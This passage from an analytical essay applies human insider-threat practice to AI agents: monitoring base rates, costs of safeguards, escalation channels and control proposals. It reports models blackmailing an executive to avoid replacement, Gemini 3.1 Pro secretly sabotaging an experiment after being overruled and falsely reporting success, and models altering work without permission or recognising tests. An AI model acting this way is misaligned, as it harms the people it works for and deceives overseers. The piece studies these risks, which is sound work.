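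The auditors chose the seven reforms because they seemed to carry the most risk, and did not select the sites as a statistical sample, so the findings do not imply that three-sevenths of all 40 reforms failed. They also checked whether the safeguards were in place, which is easier than finding out whether they would stop another Snowden. Even so, three years after Snowden's leak, the agency had more privileged users than when it first managed to count them, despite having strong reasons to reduce privileged access. The lesson for a company that deploys agents is that it should be able to list the ones with broad credentials before it promises to reduce their number.

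### Warnings that nobody followed up

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) drew ten lessons for managers of nuclear sites from failures at intelligence agencies, armed forces, banks and other organisations. They chose the cases because something had gone badly wrong, so readers can't use them to estimate how often programs fail, but can learn from them what can go wrong after a program has noticed something.

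In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, and an FBI-run counterterrorism task force had obtained his emails with a foreign terrorist. The Army destroyed its detailed local files on officers whenever they changed posts, and the evaluations of Hasan it kept were all positive. Two of the task force's offices each believed the other was monitoring his emails. The office responsible for the case looked only at the evaluations, and an official there decided the emails were research.

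Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. He also knew how to avoid jobs that required a polygraph. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, passed his polygraph tests.

False alarms were the main problem at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and hammered on the wall of the storage building. They set off several detectors, but the guards had apparently grown tired of investigating alarms. A new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months.

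Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems, in which 97 percent had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The study covered only saboteurs, so it can't be used to estimate how many harmless employees cause the same worry. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people in a company of 10,000 do so and three of them are saboteurs. A manager who investigates all 500 will investigate 497 harmless people, and the chance that any given one of the 500 is a saboteur is 0.6 percent, not 97 percent. The warning signs may still be worth following up.

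Tests of a security system can also mislead. Years before the break-in, the contractor guarding Y-12 told its guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. It collected $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in such exercises. Bunn and Sagan recommend realistic tests but admit they are very hard to run, because a surprise attack could get somebody hurt and an announced one doesn't measure how guards normally behave.

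### What incidents cost and how long they last

The most widely quoted cost figures come from a commercial survey, the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). The researchers interviewed 8,750 computing and security staff at 354 organisations about 7,490 incidents. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, paid for the study.

The average organisation spent $19.5 million a year on insider incidents. Careless or negligent employees caused 53 percent of them, malicious insiders 27 percent, and thieves using stolen credentials 20 percent. Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident, down from 81 in 2024, and contained only 13 percent within 30 days. Those that took less than 30 days spent an average of $14.2 million a year, compared with $21.9 million for those that took more than 90.

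Every organisation in the survey had suffered at least one material incident, so an ordinary company shouldn't expect to lose $19.5 million a year. The 67-day figure covers only discovered incidents. The incident counts are also hard to reconcile. A total of 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations works out to about 21 each, but DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) gives an average of 25.

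On its web page for the full study, the *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report*, DTEX states that companies with an insider-risk program avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. That could be true, but companies with such programs may differ in other ways, such as having better-run computer systems, and this kind of comparison can't separate those effects from the program's. DTEX, as the study's sponsor, also benefits if readers believe the figure.

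If 67 days is roughly right, insider-threat programs designed for people are much too slow for agents. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Monitoring that leads to an investigation weeks later can help a company decide whether to keep using a model, but preventing the damage requires an automatic block or narrower permissions.

### A million sessions

The polygraph calculation applies to any search for something rare. As an invented example, suppose a company's agents complete 1 million sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and an automated monitor flags 80 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

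The monitor flags 8 of the 10 harmful sessions and 0.1 percent of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. The company therefore gets about 1,008 alerts, of which only 8, or 0.8 percent, come from harmful sessions. Reviewing all the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 168 hours.

This monitor has a far lower false-positive rate than the polygraph, which in its strict setting failed 16 percent of loyal employees. But harmful sessions are a hundred times rarer here than spies were in the committee's example, so the share of real cases among the alerts is nearly as low. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, comparing the search for insiders to looking for "needles in boxes of needles."

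The reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on the false alarms:

| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | about 10,000 | 1,668 hours |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 1,000 | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | 8 | about 100 | 18 hours |

If the million sessions take a month, the 168 hours of review are about one full-time job. If they take a day, the company needs 21 people working eight hours each. Those people would see about 125 false alarms for every real one, and guards at Y-12 stopped checking alarms after a similar experience.

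A second automated check can reduce the load, as a follow-up test does in medicine. If it keeps 90 percent of the real alerts and 5 percent of the false ones, about 57 of the 1,008 alerts reach a person, and review takes less than ten hours. However, the company then catches about 7 of the 10 harmful sessions instead of 8.

Ten minutes per alert may also be too little. An analyst can quickly see that an agent deleted a folder because an engineer asked it to, but working out whether an odd change to the checkout code was a mistake or sabotage could take a day. If only 20 of the 1,008 alerts need eight hours each, they add 160 hours and nearly double the total.

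### What changes when the insider is a model

Monitoring AI agents avoids some of the expense and intrusion of monitoring employees. A company can record every instruction an agent receives and everything it does and writes, without needing the agent's consent. It also doesn't have to search anyone's medical file for signs of strain. The logs still contain information about customers and employees, so the company has to limit who reads them.

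Recording also makes investigation easier. With a model, unlike an employee, an investigator can restore the same files and instructions and rerun the session many times to see whether it would do the same thing again. Anthropic did this with the models that broke out of its test environments.

Testing is also cheaper because, as Martin and Mercer point out, a company can run huge numbers of automated tests on a model. This helps because real incidents are rare, and a few cases give only a rough estimate of how often a monitor catches them. If a monitor catches 8 of 10 real incidents, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. If staff plant 1,000 imitation incidents and it catches 800, the range narrows to about 77 to 82 percent, although the result only applies to real incidents that resemble the imitations. Martin and Mercer also suggest that a body such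 as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, somewhat like a criminal-record check. A company would need to repeat its vetting whenever the developer updates the model.

A suspended employee keeps everything they have learned, but a company can clear an AI agent's memory and restart it from a known state. Clearing the memory works well if a stranger's instructions got into the agent's notes, but it does not change aims that came from training. Staff should copy the notes before deleting them, since the notes may be the best evidence of what happened.

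The greatest difference between human insiders and AI models is how much one case reveals about the others. Catching one spy gives investigators little reason to suspect the spy's colleagues, but copies of a model share their training, so a confirmed hostile act by one is reason to suspect them all. This can make even a mediocre monitor useful. If a monitor catches only 20 percent of harmful sessions, it would find about two of ten unrelated spies who each act once, and miss the other eight. If the same hostile model is behind all ten sessions, the monitor has about an 89 percent chance of catching at least one, assuming each detection is independent, and the company can then withdraw every copy.

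Analysts need to investigate each real alert properly. If they dismiss a hostile act as a mistake, the company loses the benefit of having caught it. If they wrongly conclude that a mistake was hostile, the company may shut down thousands of agents unnecessarily. If a planted document caused the harm, the company only needs to worry about the agents that read it.

Deterrence mostly disappears when the insider is an AI model. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system meaningfully accountable, and they suggest deterring the outsiders who might try to manipulate one. Employees who misuse an agent can also still lose their jobs. But the National Research Council thought deterrence and admissions were the polygraph's likely benefits, and neither carries over easily to a model that can't be dismissed or prosecuted. The case for monitoring agents therefore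 depends mainly on what it detects and how the company responds.

### Extending government rules to AI

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* proposes that the US government extend its insider-threat programs to cover AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour, argues that an insider risk consists of authorised access and actions that could damage national security. Intent is not necessary, because official definitions already include people who cause harm unwittingly.

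On access, Apollo notes that models now run on the US military's classified networks and that GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users. Its evidence of harmful actions comes largely from research settings, where models have leaked information, attempted blackmail or sabotaged work. Apollo acknowledges that models may not behave the same way once deployed.

Most existing rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so they may not cover a model that has the same access as an employee. CISA's recent update adds material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports, but SecureWorld notes that it does not cover the risk from AI agents themselves. The National Insider Threat Task Force's glossary, however, defines a computer user as an individual or a system process acting on an individual's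 behalf, which could include many AI agents.

Apollo recommends that agencies take at least three measures: test models adversarially in the conditions they will work in, monitor them continuously to report and promptly block harmful actions, and keep strengthening controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and the monitoring. Apollo also wants rules on which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and procedures for containing such a model, revoking its permissions and formally reviewing the case.

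The proposal would settle who is responsible for a misbehaving model. At present, an agency's insider-threat staff could reasonably regard one as the computing department's problem, much as the two counterterrorism offices each left Hasan to the other. The proposal is weaker when it claims that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Models have no careers to lose, and one bad copy gives reason to suspect all the others, so agencies would have to change procedures written for individual employees as well as the definition of "insider".

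Apollo also writes that the government has "successfully" addressed insider threats from its own personnel. The NSA audit and the research on polygraphs give little support for this claim. If agencies copy the existing system, they could certify that every model has a monitor and a file without knowing how many harmful actions the monitor catches. They could avoid this by requiring each program to report its results on planted incidents, the number of false alarms and the time from alert to containment. Agencies have found such figures hard to obtain for people, but they could collect them for models from the start.

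## Incentives, channels for objection and the effects of distrust

Permissions, compartments, second signatures and monitoring limit what an insider can do or get away with. They don't give the insider a reason to behave well, and they can backfire with people. An employee who feels like a suspect may put in less effort, stop reporting problems or, in rare cases, want revenge. It is much less clear whether an AI agent would react similarly.

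### When a minimum lowers the average

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) studied the human reaction with a two-person laboratory game, whose players can be thought of as an employer and a worker. The worker starts with 120 points and the employer with none. The worker chooses a number of points, *x*, to give up, and the employer receives double, so the worker ends with 120 − *x* and the employer with 2*x*. A purely selfish worker would give nothing.

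Before the worker chooses how much to give, the employer can impose a minimum or leave the choice free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Workers stated in advance what they would give in each case. Most gave less when the employer imposed a minimum, although imposing one would always benefit the employer if everyone were selfish.

| Minimum available | Average contribution, worker left free | Average contribution, minimum imposed |
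|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 25 | about 12 |
| 10 points | about 23 | about 18 |
| 20 points | about 17 | about 25 |

The lowest minimum cut employers' income by about half. The highest increased it, because the extra points it forced selfish workers to give outweighed the points that other workers stopped giving. Most of the workers who reacted badly said they took the control as a sign of distrust.

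FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, which it records as mixed. In that 2012 replication, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist but found that they were usually too small to cancel the benefit of control.

The game measured generosity, and the worst a worker could do was give the minimum, so it is weak evidence about theft or sabotage. But it suggests that weak controls can do more harm than good. If the retailer makes its engineers justify every file they open but lets them copy whatever they like, it shows distrust without preventing much theft.

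### Support, fairness and insider incidents

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, including several from its CERT computer security group, looked for a similar effect in real organisations. They use "negative incentives" for practices that constrain, monitor or punish employees. Positive incentives encourage employees to act in the organisation's interest, for example through fair pay, flexible hours and constructive supervision. The researchers consider negative incentives necessary, but warn that relying on them too heavily can alienate staff and make the threat worse.

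The researchers began with three cases in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately caused harm. Using public sources, they scored each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, connection with co-workers and perceived organisational support (how far the person believed the employer valued and cared about them). Support was negative in all three cases and engagement in two. Connection was negative in only one, as the other two insiders got on fairly well with their colleagues even while harming the organisation.

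Moore and colleagues then surveyed people who worked on insider threats, one per organisation, and received 23 usable responses. Each respondent estimated how supported and fairly treated employees felt, and how often those employees committed acts such as theft or sabotage by computer. Each additional point of support on a five-point scale was associated with about one point less misbehaviour (slope −1.04, 95 percent confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). For fairness the slope was −0.35 (−0.78 to −0.12).

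Both results are statistically significant, but they are weak evidence that support prevents insider attacks. Each respondent estimated both quantities, so someone with a low opinion of their employer may have rated everything badly. Only 22 percent of the respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Causation could also run the other way, since an organisation that has just suffered a theft may tighten its rules and become less pleasant to work for. Moore and colleagues say that they cannot generalise from this sample and that further research is needed to establish whether the relationship is causal.

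They also simulated an organisation with about 1,000 employees, 18 percent of them disgruntled. Each year 0.2 percent of the disgruntled employees attacked, which produced about six incidents in 20 years. When employees became dissatisfied at half the original rate and recovered at 1.5 times the original rate, the number of incidents fell by half. This follows largely from the assumption that attacks come from disgruntled employees. With so few incidents, a real organisation would struggle to tell whether such a change had worked.

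A later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, argues that continually strengthening command and control eventually undermines goodwill, which limits how much security organisations can get that way. That seems plausible for people, who can also work around burdensome rules.

Few of the recommended practices transfer to AI agents, which have no salary or family life. The part of the fairness survey that measures procedural justice transfers more easily. Procedural justice includes whether employees have a say in decisions that affect them and can appeal them. A deployer can give an agent a way to object without deciding whether the agent has feelings about being overruled.

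### Whether models react to distrust

The workers in Kosfeld and Falk's game knew about the control. An agent whose credential does not give it access to the customer database may never find that out, and then it has nothing to react to. But a refused request or a warning in the agent's instructions becomes part of the text that the model responds to.

*Trust Over Fear* (2026) tested how the tone of such instructions affected agents looking for software faults. In its first study, agents with trusting instructions found 15 percent fewer superficial problems but 59 percent more hidden ones than agents with ordinary instructions. In the second, which repeated each condition five times, agents with trusting instructions found 25 percent more hidden problems, while threatening instructions made no significant difference.

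Five runs could easily miss a moderate effect, so threats may still do some harm. The experiment measured thoroughness rather than misconduct, and it varied the wording without changing the agents' access. A deployer can therefore write courteous instructions for an agent and still give it a credential with limited access.

Research on how models behave in economic games is a little closer to Kosfeld and Falk's experiment. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirshner and colleagues in which models acting as employers chose a contract and models acting as workers chose how much costly effort to make. The models favoured enforceable incentives over arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought them closer to the behaviour economic theory predicts. This gives no particular reason to expect models to resent control as people do, but preferring a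 contract in a game is very different from accepting restrictions at work.

Models may also learn how to behave from what they read about AI. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that some of Claude's misconduct in tests came from science fiction, in which AI systems often behave badly. They trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate in one test fell from 65 to 19 percent. This supports the idea that depictions of AI influence a model's conduct. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether a model behaves worse after reading that its deployer regards it as a suspect.

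### A test of an escalation channel

Wiser Human, a small organisation whose founders come from risk management and software engineering, tested more directly whether methods for managing human insiders work on models. It started from the premise that even trusted employees sometimes face pressures that tempt them to misuse their access. Organisations therefore give them a way to raise the problem, such as a grievance procedure.

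It also drew on situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances of an offence rather than the character of the offender. Having a useful and legitimate alternative available makes the harmful act relatively less attractive.

Wiser Human tested ten models in Anthropic's simulated workplace, where a model may blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and collected 66,600 samples. One countermeasure was an escalation channel, through which the model could report its concern to someone else, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review. The pause gives the model time, which it could otherwise get by blackmail. The independent review means the decision no longer rests only with the person the model might threaten. Wiser Human also tested compliance bulletins, which companies use to remind staff of the rules.

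Without any of these measures, the models resorted to blackmail in 38.7 percent of samples. With the best-performing measure, they did so in 0.85 percent. Wiser Human reports that both channels and compliance cues steered models towards safer actions, and that the main findings held for all ten models. The channel may not account for the whole reduction, because 0.85 percent is the best result from a set of measures that included reminders. The average could also hide differences between models. If each model supplied a tenth of the samples, one model that used blackmail 8.5 percent of the time and nine that never did would produce the same figure.

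Such a channel required no retraining, so a deployer that cannot change a model's weights could still set one up. Wiser Human suggests that the channel would leave fewer harmful actions for monitoring to catch.

#### What the lower rate measures

A fall in blackmail could mean that the models had become less willing to do harm, or only that fewer of them faced the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, provide a way to separate the two. They study conflicts in which a model can either do something harmful to preserve its goal or refuse and lose the goal. Some responses do neither, for example because the model refers the matter to a person. The rate of harmful action is therefore

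rate of harm = (share of responses that choose harm or refusal) × (share of those that choose harm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no channel for objection chooses harm or refusal in 80 percent of its responses, and harm in half of those. The rate of harm is 40 percent. Given a channel, the model uses it in most responses and chooses harm or refusal in only 4 percent, half of which are still harmful. The rate of harm falls to 2 percent, although the model is just as ready as before to choose harm over losing its goal. If the channel is later closed, or the model comes to expect that nobody will answer, the old rate may return.

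That would still be a useful result, because the channel would reduce harm even if it didn't change the model's motives. But a low rate with the channel open is poor evidence that the model would be safe without it, and a deployer should not widen the model's access on that basis.

#### One scenario and older models

All the samples came from variations on one artificial scenario. Jaipersaud and Creager found that how a conflict is presented can considerably change the rate of harm. In their tests of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a fictional context shifted its preferences towards refusal. Asking the model to act through a software tool instead of in free text raised the rate of harm, while making it discover the relevant facts itself lowered the rate. More important goals also shifted the model towards harm. The 38.7 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents would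 blackmail people in real offices, and the effect of a channel may differ there too.

The tested models are also old. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's agentic-misalignment test. A channel for objection cannot lower a rate that is already zero, so repeating the experiment on these newer models would show very little.

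Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but that the model still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than some later models did. A channel for objections might help in those situations, but a test that the model already passes cannot show whether it would.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in June 2025, so later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by using models whose initial training predated publication. Even a model that was never trained on such descriptions may suspect a test when a company gives it both damaging information about an executive and an official route for complaints.

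### Models that would not use the channel

The argument for giving a model a channel for objections is that some harmful acts are a means to an end, and an agent that can get a fair hearing by asking has less reason to threaten anyone. The counterargument is that this works only for a model that is willing to ask. A model whose aims conflict with its deployer's has a good reason to stay silent, because an objection would reveal those aims and might lead the developer to retrain it. It could use the channel for small complaints and still hide those aims.

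*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares an AI safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with the British government's guidance on human insiders. It grants that the dangers of scheming may never materialise if an agent has no motive. But the safety case it examines assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies on monitoring, controls and recovery, and the paper concludes that AI will need oversight and control just as human insiders do. It also notes that an outsider may manipulate an insider. A channel for objections does little to prevent this, because an agent that believes a stranger's false instructions sees nothing to report.

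Wiser Human accepts most of this, and describes its measures as complementary to alignment and to monitoring and constraining models. How much of the risk a channel could remove is still disputed. Let *s* be the share of the risk from hostile intent that comes from models that would use a channel if they had one. If the channel prevents 98 percent of that share, as the best measure did in the blackmail test, then 1 − 0.98*s* of the risk remains.

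| Share of the risk from models that would use a channel (invented) | Risk remaining |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 12% |
| 50% | about 51% |
| 10% | about 90% |

Nobody knows the value of *s*. It probably falls as the possible harm becomes more serious, because a model planning something that no reviewer would approve gains nothing by asking. A channel therefore gives the retailer no reason to restore the agent's access to the customer database.

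#### When the answer is no

A fair review will sometimes go against the agent, which then has the same motive as before. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated research project in which this had already happened. Each model played the project's main research agent and learned from old messages that it had twice objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. The project leader had then told it the decision was final and restricted its right to post in the discussion.

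Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would just restart it, so it planted a file that cancelled the intended change. It then reported a successful run and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of its 20 runs. The other ten models never acted covertly in a combined 200 runs, although several often blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team they had done so.

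Every run used the same basic scenario, so the results cannot show whether Gemini would have behaved better with its posting rights intact. They show that being overruled and silenced was not enough to make most models act in secret. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had refined the scenario by testing it on some of the models, including Gemini. Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to tell whether the suspicion made a difference.

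#### Setting up a channel at the retailer

The retailer could give the agent one extra tool for objecting to a task, which sends a short explanation to a reviewer outside the team that assigned the work. The gateway suspends the disputed action, the reviewer replies within a fixed time, and the log records both the objection and the answer. If the reviewer rejects the objection, the agent's permissions should be no wider than before. They could be narrower for the disputed task, since the agent has just declared an interest in the outcome, or someone else could finish the task.

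The guaranteed pause should cover only the disputed work. If an objection could also delay the agent's shutdown, the agent could keep itself running by objecting repeatedly. Any such delay would conflict with Nadella's principle that an authorised person can stop a model mid-task.

Reviews also take time. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent completes 1,000 tasks a week and objects to 2 percent of them. If each review takes half an hour, the reviewer spends ten hours a week on them. Many of the objections may be mistaken, and a stranger could plant instructions that make the agent object to everything. The retailer can limit how many ordinary objections reach a person each day, but a low limit might keep an important one from being reviewed.

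A hostile agent could abuse the channel. Wiser Human worries that, over longer tasks, a model might report people selectively to discredit those who could later restrict its autonomy. The reviewer therefore has to check an accusation against the logs before acting on it, as with an anonymous complaint about an employee. The agent should have no say in which reviewer receives the accusation.

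## Adding up the cost in lost work

Reviewers spend time on objections, approvals, alerts and requests to move files between compartments. Each task can seem small by itself, but a deployer judging whether its safeguards are worthwhile needs to know the total burden, including the value of the work that agents would otherwise have done.

### A day's costs

The total has six components.

| Component | What the deployer loses | Daily cost |
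|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The value of legitimate tasks that a safeguard blocks | *NrV* |
| Review | The time of the people who check agents' work | *NhR* |
| Waiting | The value that work loses by arriving late | *W* |
| Monitors | Computing for the models that watch the agents | *mC* |
| Engineering and upkeep | The pay of people who build, test and update the safeguards | *E* |
| Tasks never attempted | The value of work that nobody gives to an agent because it lacks the access | *U* |

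daily cost = *NrV* + *NhR* + *W* + *mC* + *E* + *U*

Here *N* is the number of tasks a day, *r* the share that safeguards wrongly refuse, and *V* the value of one task. A person reviews a share *h* of the tasks, at a cost of *R* each. *C* is the agents' daily computing bill, and *m* is the fraction that monitoring adds to it.

Suppose a company's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day worth $50 each (all numbers here are invented). Safeguards wrongly block 5 percent of them, which costs 1,000 × 0.05 × $50 = $2,500. People review 10 percent of all tasks. Each review takes six minutes at $120 an hour, or $12, so the 100 reviews cost $1,200. Monitoring adds 3 percent to a $10,000 computing bill, or $300. If the other three components are zero, the total is $4,000 a day. That is 8 percent of the tasks' $50,000 gross value, or 10 percent of the $40,000 left after paying the computing bill.

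The $2,500 figure is right only if a refused task loses all its value. If an employee can finish the task by hand in ten minutes, the company loses $20 of the employee's time instead of the task's full $50 value.

### Refusals and reviews

The total changes a good deal with the refusal rate and the share of tasks that people review:

| Wrongly refused | 2% reviewed | 10% reviewed | 50% reviewed | 100% reviewed |
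|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,040 | $2,000 | $6,800 | $12,800 |
| 5% | $3,040 | $4,000 | $8,800 | $14,800 |
| 10% | $5,540 | $6,500 | $11,300 | $17,300 |

Each extra percentage point of refusals costs $500 a day, about four times the $120 cost of an extra point of review. But the review rate could rise further. A company would soon stop using agents if half of all legitimate tasks were refused, while a cautious company might well have a person check everything, which alone would cost $12,000 a day.

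For a doubtful task, asking a person is usually cheaper than refusing. If the company sent its 50 wrongly refused tasks to a reviewer who approved them, it would spend $600 on review instead of losing $2,500. At $120 an hour, review costs more than refusal if it takes over 25 minutes per task. The benefit also depends on the reviewer reading the requests, since a reviewer who approves out of habit would let through the harmful tasks that the safeguard had correctly stopped.

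Real refusal rates are hard to put into the formula because some are measured per task and others per command. Jing's divided system refused 11.1 percent of legitimate tasks in a benchmark, which would cost $5,550 a day here. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands, but a task can require many commands. If blocks are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 4 percent for a task with 10 commands, 18 percent for 50 commands, and 33 percent for 100.

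Most of those blocks probably don't end the task, because the agent can try another command or ask the user. If one in ten interrupted tasks failed (another invented number), the refusal rate for 50-command tasks would be about 1.8 percent. Auto mode also misses about 17 percent of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Making it stricter would catch more of them but probably block more harmless commands too.

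### Costs that nobody records

The $4,000 total left out waiting, engineering and tasks never attempted. Suppose that each of the 100 reviewed tasks waits two hours and loses $2 of its value per hour, which costs $400. Two engineers each spend eight hours a day maintaining the safeguards at $120 an hour, which costs $1,920. The agents' permissions also rule out ten larger jobs a day, such as tracing a fault across several systems, each worth $500 after computing costs. These lost jobs don't appear in any log, but at $5,000 they are the largest item and bring the total to $11,320.

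Anthropic's experience suggests that the engineering problems caused by isolating an agent can be hard to predict. Its office agent, Claude Cowork, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. Anthropic found that any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the product unusable, so it moved the agent out and left inside only the code that the agent runs. The isolation also kept out the software that corporate security teams use to monitor their computers. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

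A well-chosen safeguard can also reduce the work that another creates. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that let it work freely inside a project folder but blocked network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84 percent. The same reduction in the invented company's reviews would cut their cost from $1,200 a day to $192, saving enough to pay for about eight hours of an engineer's time.

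Tasks never attempted may matter more than the others because companies often discover what agents are good for by changing how they work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A company that keeps its agents on narrow tasks may never reorganise in this way, and so never learn what it gave up. However, all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and companies that found AI disappointing may have been less likely to remain customers.

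The retailer could estimate some of these quantities directly. It could check a random sample of refusals each week to see how many were legitimate, and its engineers could note the jobs they didn't give the agent because it lacked permission. The retailer could also loosen the agent's permissions for a random selection of low-risk tasks and compare the results.

METR ran into two problems when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study could not reliably measure the time developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once. More developers also declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The study therefore lost the people who probably benefited most, which likely made the measured speed-up too low. A trial of strict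 safeguards could lose volunteers for the same reason, and would then underestimate how much work is lost to the safeguards.

### Why better agents make safeguards more expensive

Suppose an agent works for an hour and then waits half an hour for approval, so it spends a third of the total time waiting. If a newer agent does the same work in six minutes, it still waits for 30 of the 36 minutes, or 83 percent. The company gets the result only 2.5 times as fast, even though the agent works ten times as fast.

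*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked, and human attention had already become the bottleneck. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that an agent sits idle for 80 percent of an interactive session, waiting for a person to answer. Fortune's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead attributes 80 percent of session *delays* to agents waiting for people. If Dominguez's figure is right, an agent that worked twice as fast would shorten the average session by only 10 percent.

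Much of this waiting is probably unrelated to security, since an agent also waits for its next instruction or for an answer to a question. An idle agent also may not matter, because an employee can start another one while the first waits. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting does harm mainly when it delays something people need, such as a working checkout page.

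Reading is a harder limit, because even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Dominguez puts the figure for engineering and research staff at 424 hours per person per week, and a week has only 168. So if the number of tasks grows faster than the number of reviewers, the share that people review has to fall, whatever the company's policy is. Employees have responded by building tools to watch their agents and by having agents review other agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents in these ways rose from 10 to 22 percent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Some of that effort would be necessary even if everyone fully trusted the agents, because somebody has to check the quality of the work.

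Refusing a capable agent also wastes more work than refusing a poor one, because no work is lost if the agent would have failed anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If such a task takes a person three hours at a hypothetical $120 an hour, refusing it lost an expected $83 of work in March and $166 in October.

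How often agents succeed depends on the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of these checks but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve OpenAI's models to users. If the tasks are equally valuable, refusing an agent permission to check a training run therefore loses about three times as much useful work as refusing it a coding task. Strict rules lose the least work where agents mostly fail, but a company that never loosens them may not notice when the agents improve.

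The total cost of safeguards can rise while their share of the value falls. If the invented company's tasks become worth $500 each and nothing else changes, refusals cost $25,000 a day and the three original components come to $26,500. That is more than six times the earlier total, but only 5.3 percent of the gross value instead of 8 percent. Even if each review now takes an hour, the share is 7.5 percent. It rises above 8 percent only if something else gets worse too, such as the refusal rate. That could easily happen, because longer tasks need more permissions. With hour-long reviews and a refusal rate of 10 percent, the safeguards would take about 12.5 percent.

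### What AI companies have at stake

AI companies use their own agents heavily. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. Emberson finds that usage has recently been doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). That can't continue for long, since twelve doublings would bring the median researcher's usage to almost $10 million a day.

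These amounts measure how much researchers want agents, but not how much the agents are worth. OpenAI does not buy its own models at list price, and a researcher who isn't personally paying has little reason to stop adding agents when another one is worth less than it costs.

METR's investigation of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the benefit. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that AI is speeding up the company's research considerably. The main estimates, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), are that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, and that AI assistance is responsible for about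 80 percent of the speed-up.

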